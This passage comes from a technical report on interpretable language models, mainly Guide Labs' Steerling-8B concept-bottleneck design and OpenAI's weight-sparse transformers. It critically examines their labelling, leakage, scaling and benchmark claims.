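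Tokas and colleagues compared how the imitators' weights ranked the concepts with a reference ranking, which they made by blacking out each concept in pictures fed to the original model. A perfect match would give a rank correlation of 1. On everyday scenes, with 103 concepts and 20 classes, imitators using ResNet-18 features had correlations of 0.018 to 0.059 across three original models. On faces, imitators using the stronger SigLIP features had correlations of 0.197 to 0.291.

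The imitators are probably not the only cause of the mismatch. A weight measures the effect of adding one unit of a concept, while blacking out a region measures the effect of removing the concept entirely, so the two can rank concepts differently even in a linear model. Pictures with blacked-out regions also differ from the training pictures. But correlations near zero are too low to treat these weights as a description of the original model.

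### Thirty-three thousand concepts without human labels

A language model writes about everything, so a list of 112 concepts would not get it far. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs had other models do the labelling for Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They proceeded as follows:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, about 150 tokens long for most text. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk.
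2. They grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and threw out about 17,000 that made no sense. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left a library of 33,732 concepts.
3. They trained a small network on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks. It then labelled the entire training corpus, some 11 billion chunks.

The labelling network has 0.6 billion weights. At the usual two operations per weight per token, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling-8B.

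The labels are also rough. Mistral rated how clearly each concept was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), with 3 meaning moderately present. The concepts from the second step averaged 3.50, but the small network's labels, the kind Steerling-8B trained on, averaged 2.94. In a separate study, nine annotators tried to name concepts from their most typical words. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight people later rated names without knowing who had written them, giving Mistral's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names by other people 3.50. That comparison covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand.

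### A bottleneck with a way round it

Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer up to its last step, where it has a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state *h*, for each position in the text. A concept layer divides this list into three parts before the model computes its logits:

h = k + u + ε,  so  Y = k·w + u·w + ε·w,

where Y is the logit of one word and w is that word's list of output weights. The part k adds up the named concepts, each with its own learned direction multiplied by how strongly the model detects it. The part u does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder ε is whatever is left. In the finished model at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position.

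ε is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state and the layer removes no information. This largely explains why the model loses so little accuracy. Training has to discourage the model from relying on the remainder, and does so by randomly blanking out part of it. In a smaller model with about 1.5 billion weights, Madsen and colleagues deleted the remainder entirely, which makes the bottleneck strict. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending from four, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, so they kept the remainder.

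The finished base model has a published "concept contribution" score of 0.876. The score is the combined size of the parts of a logit that come from named and unnamed concepts, divided by the combined size of those parts and the remainder. The remainder therefore accounts for 12.4% on average, and for 10.7% in the version trained to follow instructions. Because the score counts named and unnamed concepts together, the share that named concepts leave unexplained in the base model is at least 12.4% and could be much larger. For example, if named concepts add 2 to a logit, unnamed ones 6.8 and the remainder 1.2, the score is 0.88, although named concepts supply only a fifth of the logit. The score also ignores signs, so parts that cancel each other count in full.

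To limit leakage during training, the developers gave the model the labelled concepts instead of its own estimates, always at first and later half of the time. In the smaller test model, phasing out the labels completely did not change accuracy, but the score for how well concepts matched their names stalled at 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7. The developers did phase out the labels later in Steerling-8B's training, because nobody supplies them when the model is in use, and the score stayed at 3.77.

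### Does the price grow with size?

Madsen and colleagues trained dozens of smaller models to find out whether the penalty for adding the concept layer grows with model size. They used the usual design, which predicts the next word, and Steerling-8B's design, which fills in masked words in blocks of 64 tokens. They trained each with and without the concept layer. For each amount of computing, they tried several model sizes, found the one with the lowest loss, and fitted a curve through these lowest points.

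The curves for models with concepts fell slightly faster than those for models without. The library has 33,732 entries at every model size, so the concept layer makes up 89% of the smallest model and 4% of Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest models perform badly and the later improvement look steep, so the faster fall is not evidence that concepts help. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability shifts the curve by a small, fixed amount, with no growing penalty.

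The evidence fits this conclusion but covers a limited range of computing. The experiments are described as spanning three orders of magnitude of computing, but the listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted by the curve from the smaller models.

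The layer's share also stays small only if the library doesn't grow. Each named concept needs two lists of weights as long as the hidden state, one to detect the concept and one for its direction. At Steerling-8B's width, 33,732 concepts take about 280 million weights. Guide Labs says it wants to reach millions of concepts, and one million would take 8.2 billion weights, as many as the whole model has now.

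### Steerling-8B beside other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that, it says, were trained with 2 to 16 times more computing. The table shows average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the instruction-following versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
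| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the base version of Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the other models. That is true of the average of the six, which is 57.8, but the best of them scores nearly 16 points higher than Steerling-8B. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use, scores about a quarter below the average of the five models it was compared with, which is 45.4.

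It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to interpretability. Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with other companies' models, which had different data and more training, rather than with an otherwise identical model that lacked the concept layer. It tested its own model and took most of the other scores from published reports. The developers also made mistakes unrelated to concepts, such as starting with training text that contained little mathematics or code, and they had to add more in a final stage.

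One of the problems did come from the interpretable design, which relies on training with masked text. The developers raised the share of masked words to about 80% towards the end of the main training run. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, started to fall around the midpoint and ended at 29.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with lighter masking and better text, brought the score back up to 46.4%. Masking at a sensible rate may lower scores much less, but developers who train models the usual way don't have to find that rate.

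### Sparse weights, and the distance to leading models

The concept layer leaves the transformer beneath it opaque. OpenAI tried to make the inside readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Its researchers trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For a simple task, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it, they then removed every unit the model didn't need. The remaining circuit was small enough to read. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention step carries that information to where the closing mark belongs. On average, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss.

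The OpenAI researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing, both to train and to run, than an ordinary model of the same ability, a far larger increase than for any other design in this section. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also experimented with linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that people could read the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. Explanations obtained that way have to pass the same tests as those from any other trained explainer.

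Steerling-8B is by far the larger of the two efforts, but it is still small. Its training took about a quarter of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, took 500 times as much as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B is also much less capable, solving 8.5% of HumanEval before its instruction training. Leading models had almost completely solved that set of short programming exercises by 2024.
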